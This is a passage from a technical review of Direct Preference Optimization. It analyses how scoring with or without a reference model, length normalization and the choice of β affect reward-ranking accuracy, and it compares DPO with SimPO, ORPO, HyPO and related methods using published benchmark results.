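| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The DPO model beat the explicit model on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points, when scored with the reference. Removing the reference lowered its scores by 6 to 14 points, to an average of 50.1, which is almost exactly chance, and put it last on every dataset. This comparison is better controlled than the RewardBench one because the training data and the reference are known.

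The reference can change how DPO ranks responses because a different amount is subtracted from each response's log-probability. Liu, Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO did better than the explicit models because the reference "scales" the reward, but scaling wouldn't change the rankings, so it can't explain the improvement.

The drop also doesn't show that the reference is why DPO beat the explicit models, since those models have no reference and still did better than the DPO models scored without one. DPO training fits a log-ratio to the data, so leaving out half of that ratio afterwards damages the score. Finding out what the reference contributes would also require training a model without it. Razin and colleagues did this with one of their models, and its comparison with explicit reward models came out much the same as before.

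Scoring against the reference doesn't remove style bias either. When scored this way, the Nectar model was right in 86.7% of Easy comparisons but only 25.4% of Hard ones, so it strongly preferred elaborate answers. The model trained on Anthropic's dialogues leaned the other way, with 53.6% on Easy and 69.6% on Hard. Both models had the same reference, so the difference must come from the preference data. In Normal comparisons, the four DPO models were much closer together, at 60% to 64%.

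These accuracies are only a rough guide to a reward model's usefulness in training. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of explicit reward models with the performance of policies trained on them with PPO. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, and with so few models neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Separating the missing correction from the length penalty

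Dropping the reference from a summed log-ratio removes the correction for how likely each response was before DPO training. It also leaves a sum of log-probabilities, which favors short responses. The example of the refusal and the harmful answer shows only the first effect because the two responses had equal lengths. The second effect can be seen in RM-Bench's chat responses, where correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed one. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, their totals would be −20 and −175.5, and few differences in quality could make up for that gap.

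This effect can't be seen in RM-Bench's average. A score that always favoured the shorter response would get the Hard comparisons right, the Easy ones wrong, and about half of the Normal ones right, since their lengths are similar. It would average about 50%, the same as always favouring the longer response or choosing at random. The averages without a reference, 44.6% to 54.4%, are therefore compatible with a strong length penalty but don't prove one. Separate accuracies on the Easy and Hard comparisons would show whether there is one, but Liu, Yao and colleagues report those only for scoring with the reference.

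A length penalty does not explain the largest losses in accuracy on RewardBench well. The right choice is a refusal or another harmless reply in 490 of the 740 Safety pairs, and a real answer in the other 250. Refusals tend to be shorter than real answers. If they always were, a score that favoured short responses would get about 66% of these pairs right, but the estimated accuracies without a reference are only 34% to 47%. Always choosing the response that answers the request would give 34%, which is roughly Nous Hermes's accuracy.

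The plain probabilities therefore seem to favour answering, even when the answer is harmful and probably longer. One possible reason is that Lambert and colleagues divided by length. They warn that unnormalized sums penalize long responses and describe normalization as an option, but they don't say whether their table uses it. If it doesn't, other differences between the responses must have outweighed the penalty. Either way, the missing reference correction looks like the main cause in Safety.

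A direct test would score the same pairs in four ways:

| | Sum over tokens | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| With the training reference | Log-ratio | Log-ratio divided by length |
| Without a reference | Log-probability | Log-probability divided by length |

The two scores in the right-hand column treat length the same way, so any difference in their accuracy would come from the reference. The two in the bottom row differ only in how they treat length. If averaging recovered most of the lost accuracy, the length penalty would be the main cause of the drop, and users without a reference could largely fix it by averaging. If averaging recovered little, the main cause would be the loss of the reference's correction for each response.

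Averaging has its own bias towards long, predictable text, so the test should also use pairs of equal length. RM-Bench already contains many pairs of nearly equal length. Its concise mathematical solutions, for example, average 319 tokens when correct and 321 when incorrect. On such pairs, a summed score penalises both responses almost equally for length, so any accuracy lost without the reference must have another cause.

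Wu and Echarghaoui ranked responses by length-normalized probability when they compared DPO models trained with different references. They did not compare those rankings with log-ratios, so their results can't separate the two causes.

### How benchmarks treat the reference now

The scores above come from models from 2023 and 2024, and the leaderboards have changed since, but the arithmetic applies to any DPO model. The version of *RewardBench* published in 2025 still defines a DPO model's score as a log-ratio, but its main text no longer discusses scoring without a reference.

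Papers still differ in whether they score a DPO model against its training reference. RMGAP (2026) scored a Tulu 3 model against its known SFT model. Reward Auditor's convention allows scoring without a reference, so one DPO model could be scored by a log-ratio and another by a plain log-probability. If the second model scored low, the cause might be the missing reference rather than a flaw in its preference training.

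Someone who can only guess the reference can test the guess on pairs whose better response is obvious, scoring them once with the guessed reference and once with none. The correct reference shouldn't make the rankings much less accurate, so a drop like Qwen's in Chat is a warning sign. Passing this test doesn't confirm the guess, since an earlier version of the right model could pass it too.

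## Should the reward ranking agree with the model's own probabilities?

A DPO model can give the better of two responses a higher implicit reward but a lower probability. Critics call this a defect because the policy's probabilities, not its implicit rewards, determine which responses users receive. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that ranking by probability therefore matters more in practice than ranking by reward. The natural defence is that DPO's objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, so even a perfectly trained policy keeps some of the reference's ranking mistakes.

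Researchers measure the accuracy of the two rankings separately. Reward ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. RewardBench and RM-Bench report this measure for DPO models. Probability ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher probability under the policy.

### When the two rankings agree

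Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward gives, for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) = (reward gap)/β + log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The left side is the policy gap and the last term is the reference gap. If the reference model assigns y_w a higher probability than y_l, any positive reward gap gives a positive policy gap, so the rankings agree. If it assigns y_l the higher probability, the rankings agree only when the reward gap is larger than β times the size of the reference gap.

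In the earlier three-response example, A has a probability of 0.70 under the reference model and B has 0.10, so the reference gap for B over A is −1.946. B's reward is higher by 1, so the policy gap is 1/β − 1.946, which is positive only if β is below 0.514. At the example's β of 1, the gap is −0.946, and the policy produces A 2.6 times as often as B. The threshold for C over A is lower, so the probabilities of all three responses follow the order of their rewards only when β is below 0.399.

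Reference gaps between real responses can be much larger. Kim and colleagues measured an average of −38.6 for their SFT model. With that gap and β = 0.1, the reward gap has to exceed 3.86 for the trained model to give y_w the higher probability, so at least 98% of people must prefer y_w. At β = 0.01, a 60% preference is enough.

### Measured and idealized accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues state the same condition in terms of votes. If a share α of people prefer y_w, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(α/(1 − α)), so at the optimum

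π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

With several votes on each pair, we can therefore work out which pairs a perfectly trained policy would rank correctly. The researchers did this for the validation set of AlpacaFarm, which has four votes per pair, and compared this idealized accuracy with that of published models. Two of the models were trained with DPO (Zephyr and Tulu 2) and two with RLHF. The table gives accuracy in percent. The idealized figures are the lowest, median and highest over five values of β from 0.01 to 10.

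| Model | Total log-probability, measured | Total, idealized | Average per token, measured | Average, idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 42 | 90 / 99 / 100 | 54 | 86 / 98 / 100 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 42 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 40 | 67 / 93 / 100 | 54 | 73 / 73 / 97 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 |

The models did slightly better than guessing by average log-probability and worse than guessing by total log-probability. By total log-probability, the SFT versions of Zephyr and Tulu 2 ranked 41.5% and 41.9% of the pairs correctly, and after DPO both ranked 42.1% correctly. These pairs came from AlpacaFarm, which Zephyr was not trained on, but the results were no better on UltraFeedback, which it was trained on. The UltraFeedback test required putting four responses in the exact order, which a random ordering does 4.2% of the time.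 Zephyr's accuracy by average log-probability rose from 2.7% to 3.5% after DPO.

The idealized figures are less reliable than the measured ones. When all four raters agreed, the researchers set α to 99.9%, which gives a reward gap of 6.9. But if only 80% of people prefer a response, four raters will still all choose it 41% of the time, and the true gap is then 1.4. The lower ends of the ranges for total log-probability also look too high for the formula. At β = 10, even an α of 99.9% only doubles the reference's odds in favor of the preferred response, so the optimal policy should keep almost all of the reference's ordering and rank little more than 42% of the pairs correctly. It could reach 90% only if those reference odds were between one half and one for nearly half of all pairs, which is implausible for whole responses.

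At β = 0.1, by contrast, an α of 99.9% multiplies the odds by about 10³⁰, and a three-to-one vote multiplies them by 59,000. The optimum at this common setting should therefore rank many more pairs correctly than the trained models do. The penalty for moving away from the reference model explains why some pairs stay in the wrong order, but it probably doesn't explain an accuracy as low as 42%.

### Why training rarely corrects the order

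Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs during training. With Pythia, the loss fell steadily and the reward gaps grew. But when the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

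They explain this by working out how low the loss on a pair has to go before its order changes. If the reference gap is −c, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss is at most

−log σ(βc)

The loss on each pair starts at 0.69. For B and A in the example, with β at 1, it has to fall to 0.13 before the preferred response becomes the more probable one. With β at 0.1, it has to fall to 0.02 for a reference gap of −38.6 and to 0.00005 for a gap of −100. The average loss over the dataset can fall a long way because reward gaps grow on pairs that were already in the right order. The hardest pairs in the experiment were much longer than the easy ones, as one would expect if small differences per token add up to a large reference gap.

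The same effect appears in DPO's gradient, where a pair's weight starts to fall as soon as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still gives the wrong response a higher probability. The table tracks responses A and B at β = 1, when B is the preferred response.

| Policy gap for B over A | Weight in DPO | Weight without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| −1.946 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
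| −0.946 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 0 (equal probabilities) | 0.13 | 0.50 |

By the time the two responses are equally probable, DPO has reduced the pair's weight to a quarter of its initial value. Without a reference model, the weight stays above one half until the preferred response is more probable than the other.

Whether DPO's updates shrink too early depends on the labels. In this example, a policy gap of −0.946 is the exact optimum. With a reward gap of 1, people choose B 73% of the time and A 27% of the time. Each judgment for B pushes the policy toward B with a weight of 0.27, and each judgment for A pushes it back with a weight of 0.73, so the updates cancel overall. The low weight is therefore correct for this objective. But most training pairs have only one judgment, so there is no opposing update and the falling weight only slows the policy down.

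### How β changes the two rankings

The condition for agreement implies that a smaller β should improve the ranking by probability without necessarily changing the ranking by reward. Liu and colleagues measured both rankings on UltraFeedback's validation set for the two SFT models they trained with DPO. The figures are percentages.

| β | Mistral 7B, by reward | Mistral 7B, by probability | Tulu 2 7B, by reward | Tulu 2 7B, by probability |
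|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5 | – | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

As β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the Mistral model's probability ranking accuracy rose by 21 points, while its reward ranking accuracy rose by only 5. Tulu 2's reward ranking accuracy fell slightly. At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's two accuracies differ by 22 points, so it must have ranked at least 22% of the pairs correctly by reward but wrongly by probability. At β = 0.005, the minimum is 6%.

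These results support using the log-ratio as a scorer. Its accuracy hardly depends on whether the policy's own probabilities rank responses correctly, so low ranking accuracy for those probabilities is not evidence that the implicit reward is poor.

Liu and colleagues also show that a model can rank responses correctly and still generate poor text. Both models' probabilities ranked responses most accurately at β = 0.005, the same setting at which Tulu 2 degenerated and Mistral's benchmark score fell. They found that a smaller β drastically changes the probabilities of more tokens, which they think makes the model unstable.

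The DPO policy gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that its reward ranked correctly. This share is zero for SimPO by definition. SimPO can still rank a pair incorrectly by both measures, but Meng and colleagues report that its reward was more accurate than DPO's on held-out pairs.

### Ignoring the reference when it is wrong

Using a better reference model reduces the disagreement but leaves much of it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computed reference gaps on UltraFeedback's training pairs for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, an SFT model and a model trained further with SimPO. The SimPO model ranked more pairs correctly than the other two, but it still gave the rejected response the higher total probability in about 45% of the pairs.

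They call such pairs "pessimistic", and use the term "premature satisfaction" for the loss of gradient weight on a pair that the policy still ranks wrongly. Their remedy, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss but replaces the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative:

−log σ( β · [policy gap − max(0, reference gap)] )

If the reference model ranks the two responses the same way as the label, training proceeds as in DPO. If it ranks them the opposite way, the pair gets the weight it would have without a reference. In the example, the pair of B and A gets a weight of 0.72 instead of the 0.27 it gets under DPO.

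To isolate the effect of this change, Yuan, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with HyPO, starting from the same SFT model and using the same data and a β of 0.01. Probability ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. Another remedy, DPO with a small supervised loss on the preferred responses, reached only 56.3%. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the judge preferred HyPO's response over DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. The paper's larger benchmark gains come from a version that also uses the SimPO model as its reference and adds a constant margin. For the Llama 3 base model, the change to the reference gap accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points this version gained over DPO.

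HyPO favors the label over the reference when they disagree, which is a risk if the label is wrong. As Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge, if the reference correctly ranks the rejected response higher, HyPO pushes harder than DPO to reverse that ranking. Some of the mismatch also remains, because HyPO still measures progress relative to the reference on pairs where the reference agrees with the label.

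HyPO has another drawback for anyone who wants to use the trained model as a scorer, because it gives up the exact relation between policy and reward that DPO's score relies on. Suppose that people choose B over A 73% of the time and β is 1. In the judgments for B, the reference gap is −1.946 and HyPO sets it to zero. In the judgments for A, the gap has the opposite sign and HyPO keeps it. The combined loss is lowest at a policy gap of 0.65 for B over A, which puts the two responses in the right order, unlike DPO's optimum. But the true reward gap is 1, and neither score matches it. The gap in log-ratio scores is 2.60, which overstates people's preference for B at 93%, and the gap in plain log-probabilities is 0.65, which understates it at 66%.

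### Whether the order of a pair matters for generation

Ranking two given responses is a different task from generating a good one. Suppose a prompt has 100 good responses, each with a probability of 0.98%, and one bad response with a probability of 2%. The bad response is more probable than each good one, so probability ranking accuracy is 0% across the 100 good-bad pairs, even though 98% of the responses the model generates are good. If instead there is one good response at 2% and 100 bad ones at 0.98% each, the accuracy is 100%, but 98% of the responses the model generates are bad.

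A response's probability also depends on its length and wording. Preferred responses are usually longer than rejected ones, which lowers their total log-probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested 14 models on the test pairs of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts. All of them ranked 23% to 25% of the pairs correctly by total log-probability and 41% to 45% by the average per token, while random guessing would score about 50%. Averaging corrects for length, but as the researchers note, it is unclear how to sample from the averaged probabilities, so the corrected ranking doesn't describe what the model will write.

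The same researchers don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality, and their experiments support this caution. They sampled responses to 500 training prompts from Pythia 2.8B at several points during DPO training and had GPT-4 judge them. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

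In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference gap in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. With factors of 1.25 and above, which give the reference more influence than in DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With smaller factors, the policy moved farther from its starting point, and among the models that moved farthest, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate. They suspect that pushing the responses in the dataset too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. If so, the reference that keeps some pairs in the wrong order also protects the quality of the text.

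SimPO, which uses no reference model, shows a similar pattern. Meng and colleagues found that as the target margin γ increased, SimPO's reward, and therefore the average log-probability, ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but the win rate rose at first and then declined.

This evidence supports the defence of DPO for long, open-ended responses, where no single wording has much probability. In the earlier example of a refusal at −80 and a harmful answer at −70, the model will almost never produce either response verbatim. Whether it refuses depends on the combined probability of all refusals, and one pair is little evidence of that total.

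The criticism is stronger when a prompt has only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", because then the order of a pair largely decides what users see. In the three-response example, the policy at β = 1 produces B, the best response, only 21% of the time. At β = 0.3 the optimal policy would produce B 61% of the time, and its log-ratio scores would still differ by the same amounts as the true rewards.

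## Do models trained without a reference come out better?

In the paper that introduced SimPO, models trained with SimPO scored higher on chat benchmarks than models trained with DPO. Later researchers tuned DPO more thoroughly and found smaller differences. Part of SimPO's advantage comes from dividing each response's reward by its length, which DPO can do while keeping its reference model.

### SimPO's results against DPO and ORPO

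Meng and colleagues compared the methods on four starting models. The two "Base" models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public dataset of dialogues, with preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The two "Instruct" models were the instruction-tuned versions released by Mistral and Meta. For these, the researchers sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and used a small reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval 2 rates are adjusted for length.

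| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Base | Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Mistral Instruct | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 16.3 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 Base | Arena-Hard | 3.3 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 23.4 |
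| Llama 3 Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 25.8 | 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, while ORPO beat it in only one. So dropping the reference doesn't by itself produce a better model.

SimPO's largest lead, 7.5 points for Llama 3 Base on Arena-Hard, may be partly due to longer responses. Its responses there were 25% longer than DPO's, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length. For Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO's responses were slightly shorter than DPO's, and it led by only 1.2 points.

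SimPO's lead also shrank when the preference data improved. Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 Instruct experiment, using a stronger reward model to choose the pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO then scored 53.7 and DPO 48.2 after an adjustment for length. That whole lead came from the adjustment, since SimPO's responses were 11% shorter and both methods scored 47.5 without it. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 36.5 and DPO 35.2.

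Without a reference in the loss, keeping the model close to its starting point depends more on the learning rate. In the repeated experiment, SimPO's best chat score came with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. At 4 × 10⁻⁷, the model kept 77.9% in mathematics but scored only 38.8 on AlpacaEval 2. A reference doesn't always prevent this drop in accuracy. In a separate test on GSM8K, the starting model scored 68.7%, the DPO model 54.5% and the SimPO model 55.7%. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, kept its mathematical ability under both methods.

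The comparison also depends on how thoroughly each method was tuned. Meng and colleagues searched the same four learning rates for every method. For DPO, they then tried three values of β (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). For SimPO, they tried two values of β and six of γ, which allows twelve combinations. If DPO's best β was below 0.01, this search would have missed it.

### How tuning β changes the comparison

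Liu and colleagues made a narrower comparison by removing the reference from DPO without replacing it. They trained their Mistral SFT model with each objective and reported the result at the best β. They also tried using the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference, so that the score measures how much the prompt helps to explain the response.

| Training | β | AlpacaEval 2 | Probability ranking accuracy (%) | Average length in tokens |
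|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 7.57 | 43.5 | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 359 |
| Plain log-probability | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7 | 745 |
| Log-ratio to a reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2 | 389 |

DPO produced the best text, although training on the plain log-probability gave more accurate rankings of held-out responses by probability. A reference that ignored the prompt was enough to keep responses near DPO's length, but their quality was lower.

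Whether ORPO outscores DPO depends on DPO's β. Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score of 14.7 from the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, for a model trained in a comparable setting. With β at 0.1, DPO scored lower than this. Zephyr, an earlier published DPO model, scored 13.42, and the researchers' own run scored 14.03. With β at 0.01, DPO scored 16.25, higher than ORPO.

β limits how far DPO moves the policy, and ORPO has no such limit, so a comparison at β = 0.1 sets a tightly restrained DPO model against an ORPO model that was free to move farther. But the margins are small. DPO's lead of 1.55 points over ORPO is less than twice the typical standard deviation of one score on this benchmark, and the two models came from different research groups.

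Tuning β does not explain SimPO's lead on Mistral in the same way. Liu and colleagues' best DPO score is 5 points below the 21.5 that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO. The two studies used similar starting models and the same preference data, but differed in details such as batch size and the number of epochs.

The best β for the plain log-probability is 100. With this β, if the preferred response's log-probability is only 0.1 higher than the rejected response's, the score gap is already 10 and the pair has a weight of 0.00005. If it is 0.1 lower, the pair has almost full weight. Training therefore adjusts the model on wrongly ordered pairs until their order reverses and then nearly stops, which would explain the high ranking accuracy.

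In many of these wrongly ordered pairs, the preferred response is the longer one. A response ends when the model generates an end-of-sequence token, so one way to raise the longer response's probability is to make the model less likely to generate that token early. If the model has a 10% chance of stopping after each sentence, its responses average 10 sentences. Halving that chance to 5% doubles the average to 20.

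Liu and colleagues found that, among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token most. A smaller β lowered it further and made responses longer. Training on the plain log-probability, without a reference, gave the token more extreme probabilities but separated its use in preferred and rejected responses less clearly than DPO did. The model learned to keep writing, but it didn't learn as well when a good response should end. The reference seems to prevent the worst of this because it already contains a reasonable estimate of where a response ends.

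### Length bias in DPO's own score

Even with a reference, DPO's implicit reward depends on length, because it adds up small changes across tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05. A 200-token response then has an implicit reward of 1.0 and a 300-token response 1.5, although the change per token is the same.

The bias can also favor shorter responses. Wu and Echarghaoui write that the log-ratio tends to increase with length, but if training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.05, the two responses score −1.0 and −1.5, and the longer one loses. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) describes the problem more accurately, as the variance of the log-ratio growing with length. Long responses therefore tend to receive more extreme scores in both directions.

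Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, address the bias with a method called R-DPO, which adds a length term to the loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + α|y_w| − α|y_l| )

With α at 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a gap of 1 in its favour, so the pair's weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. The model learns less from preferences that length could explain. At the optimum, the log-ratio score equals r(x,y) − α|y| plus a prompt offset, where r is the reward that fits people's choices. The trained model's score therefore already includes a length penalty, much like the one DICE subtracts before ranking responses.

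In Meng and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO shortened responses on AlpacaEval 2 by 1% to 10% compared with DPO. It raised Mistral Base's score by 2.3 points but changed the other three scores by less than a point. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another modification of DPO shortened responses by 10% to 40% and improved results.

### Dividing by length while keeping the reference

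Length-normalized DPO takes SimPO's remedy for length and applies it to the log-ratio. Its score is

(β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

This lets us separate SimPO's two main changes. Meng and colleagues trained this variant on their two Mistral models. They also trained SimPO without length normalization and, separately, without the margin γ. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Score in the loss | Margin γ | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
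|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (DPO) | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| Log-ratio | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Log-ratio divided by length | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Log-probability | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| Log-probability divided by length | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| Log-probability divided by length (SimPO) | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

On Mistral Base, dividing DPO's log-ratio by length recovers 5.9 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO. Removing the reference model can't explain those 5.9 points, because length-normalized DPO still uses one.

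The effect of the reference itself is clearest when both scores are divided by length and neither loss has a margin. On Mistral Base, training without the reference lowered the result from 21.0 to 16.8. On Mistral Instruct, it raised the result from 21.7 to 30.9.

Meng and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback's preferred responses show a strong length bias, while the preferred and rejected responses in the Mistral Instruct data have similar lengths. That explains why normalization helped DPO less on Mistral Instruct, but not why it lowered the score by 5 points. A poorly scaled β is another possible cause, because β must be larger to offset dividing by length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* multiplies the ordinary β by a typical response length, found by averaging the lengths of the two responses in each training pair and taking the median across pairs.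 If that length is 300 tokens, a β of 0.05 becomes 15. Leaving β at 0.05 would be like running ordinary DPO on 300-token responses with a β of 0.00017.

Removing length normalization from SimPO did more damage than removing the margin, and left both Mistral Base and Mistral Instruct below DPO. Their text became long and repetitive. Mistral Base's responses grew by 26% on AlpacaEval 2 and 22% on Arena-Hard. Mistral Instruct's responses grew by 26% on Arena-Hard but shrank by 6% on AlpacaEval 2. Their quality fell on both benchmarks, so normalization does more than shorten responses.

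Some developers have adopted the normalized log-ratio. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, describes preference training with length-normalized DPO and a β of 5. For a 500-token response, this is equivalent to a β of 0.01 in ordinary DPO. The reason given for normalizing is that when scores are summed, the gap between two responses of different lengths partly reflects length. Meta used DPO for Llama 3, and the developers of Tulu 3 used it for their model. Some developers of open models have therefore kept the reference, but three examples can't show which objective is most common.

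Anyone who scores responses with a model trained on a length-normalized loss should divide its log-ratios by length too. Suppose a 100-token response has an average log-ratio of 0.03 per token and a 300-token response has 0.02. The short response is better by the per-token average used in training, but the summed log-ratios are 3 for the short response and 6 for the long one. RewardBench scores DPO models by the sum, so it would rank the long response higher.

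### Eight methods under one protocol

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried to control for differences in training. They compared eight methods using the same SFT models and preference pairs, and searched at least six values of β for each method.

To fit ORPO into this protocol, the researchers moved its supervised term to a separate training stage and added a β to scale the log-odds. For Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its original form scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. After separate fine-tuning and without the supervised term, it scored 24.1, against 23.4 for DPO. When the researchers kept the supervised term after separate fine-tuning, it scored only 13.4. ORPO's weak results elsewhere may therefore come from this term more than from the missing reference. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO, its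 score also fell, from 53.7 to 41.4, although its accuracy on GSM8K rose.

The main comparison also varied the form of the loss. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. IPO is also pairwise, but it uses a squared error to pull that difference towards a fixed target. A pointwise loss includes terms that push each response's score up or down on its own. The table gives, in percent, win rates on Reddit summaries for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Arena-Hard results for Llama 3.1 8B, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

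| Method | Reference | Loss | Summaries | Arena-Hard | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Yes | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | No | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | No | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Yes | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Yes | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
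| Cal-DPO | Yes | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | No | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, with the pairwise methods averaging 20.1 against 15.3. Whether a method used a reference mattered less. The two pairwise methods without a reference did slightly better than the others, but the 95% confidence intervals extend almost 2 points either way and overlap. In mathematics, SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points at both model sizes. At 14 billion parameters, most of that gap came from one of the six benchmarks.

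In the original SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same two datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and found a lead of only 2.5 points. Their best β for DPO was 0.003, below the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried. This time DPO had a more thorough search than SimPO, with six values of β at three learning rates, while SimPO had seven values of β at one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β.

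The researchers attribute the disadvantage of pointwise losses to the prompt offset, which cancels in a pairwise loss but not in a pointwise one. A pointwise method may therefore use some of the model's capacity to shift both scores together, which doesn't improve the ranking. In simulations with very small networks, the pointwise methods fell behind only when the data contained these offsets and the network had intermediate capacity. This fits the main results, where the difference was clear on Arena-Hard but absent on the easy summarization task.

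They conclude that the type of score matters less than the form of the loss. But they normalized for length only where the original methods did, so DPO and SimPO differ in both the reference and the normalization, and the two effects could cancel. On Mistral Base, for example, adding normalization to DPO gained 5.9 points, and then removing the reference lost 4.2. Repeating the protocol with length-normalized DPO would separate the two effects.

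The reference did seem to help when the SFT model was trained on little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of UltraChat before preference training. Below about 5%, or 10,000 examples, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference. With 10% of the data, every method reached at least 95% of the score it got with all of it. An SFT model with so little training is a weak model to stay close to, so it may have helped as a reference by keeping training stable.

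### From better text to better scores

Higher win rates don't show that a model trained without a reference is a better reward model. Gorbatovski and colleagues judged generated text and final answers, as did most of the comparisons above. Generating responses and scoring them are different tasks, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other, as Yuan and colleagues' best mathematical scorer did.

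The results of Liu and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. The model trained on plain log-probability, whose score is the probability itself, ranked 69.7% of UltraFeedback's validation pairs correctly. DPO's log-ratio ranked 75.1% of the same pairs correctly at β = 0.01. In this setting, the model trained with a reference was better at both scoring and writing responses.

Meng and colleagues found the opposite for SimPO, whose score was more accurate than DPO's on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Length normalization probably explains much of the difference between the two findings. These comparisons use pairs from the dataset the models were trained on, so they don't test how accurate the scores are on new wording or subjects. Lin, Razin and their colleagues found the largest differences between reward models in those cases.

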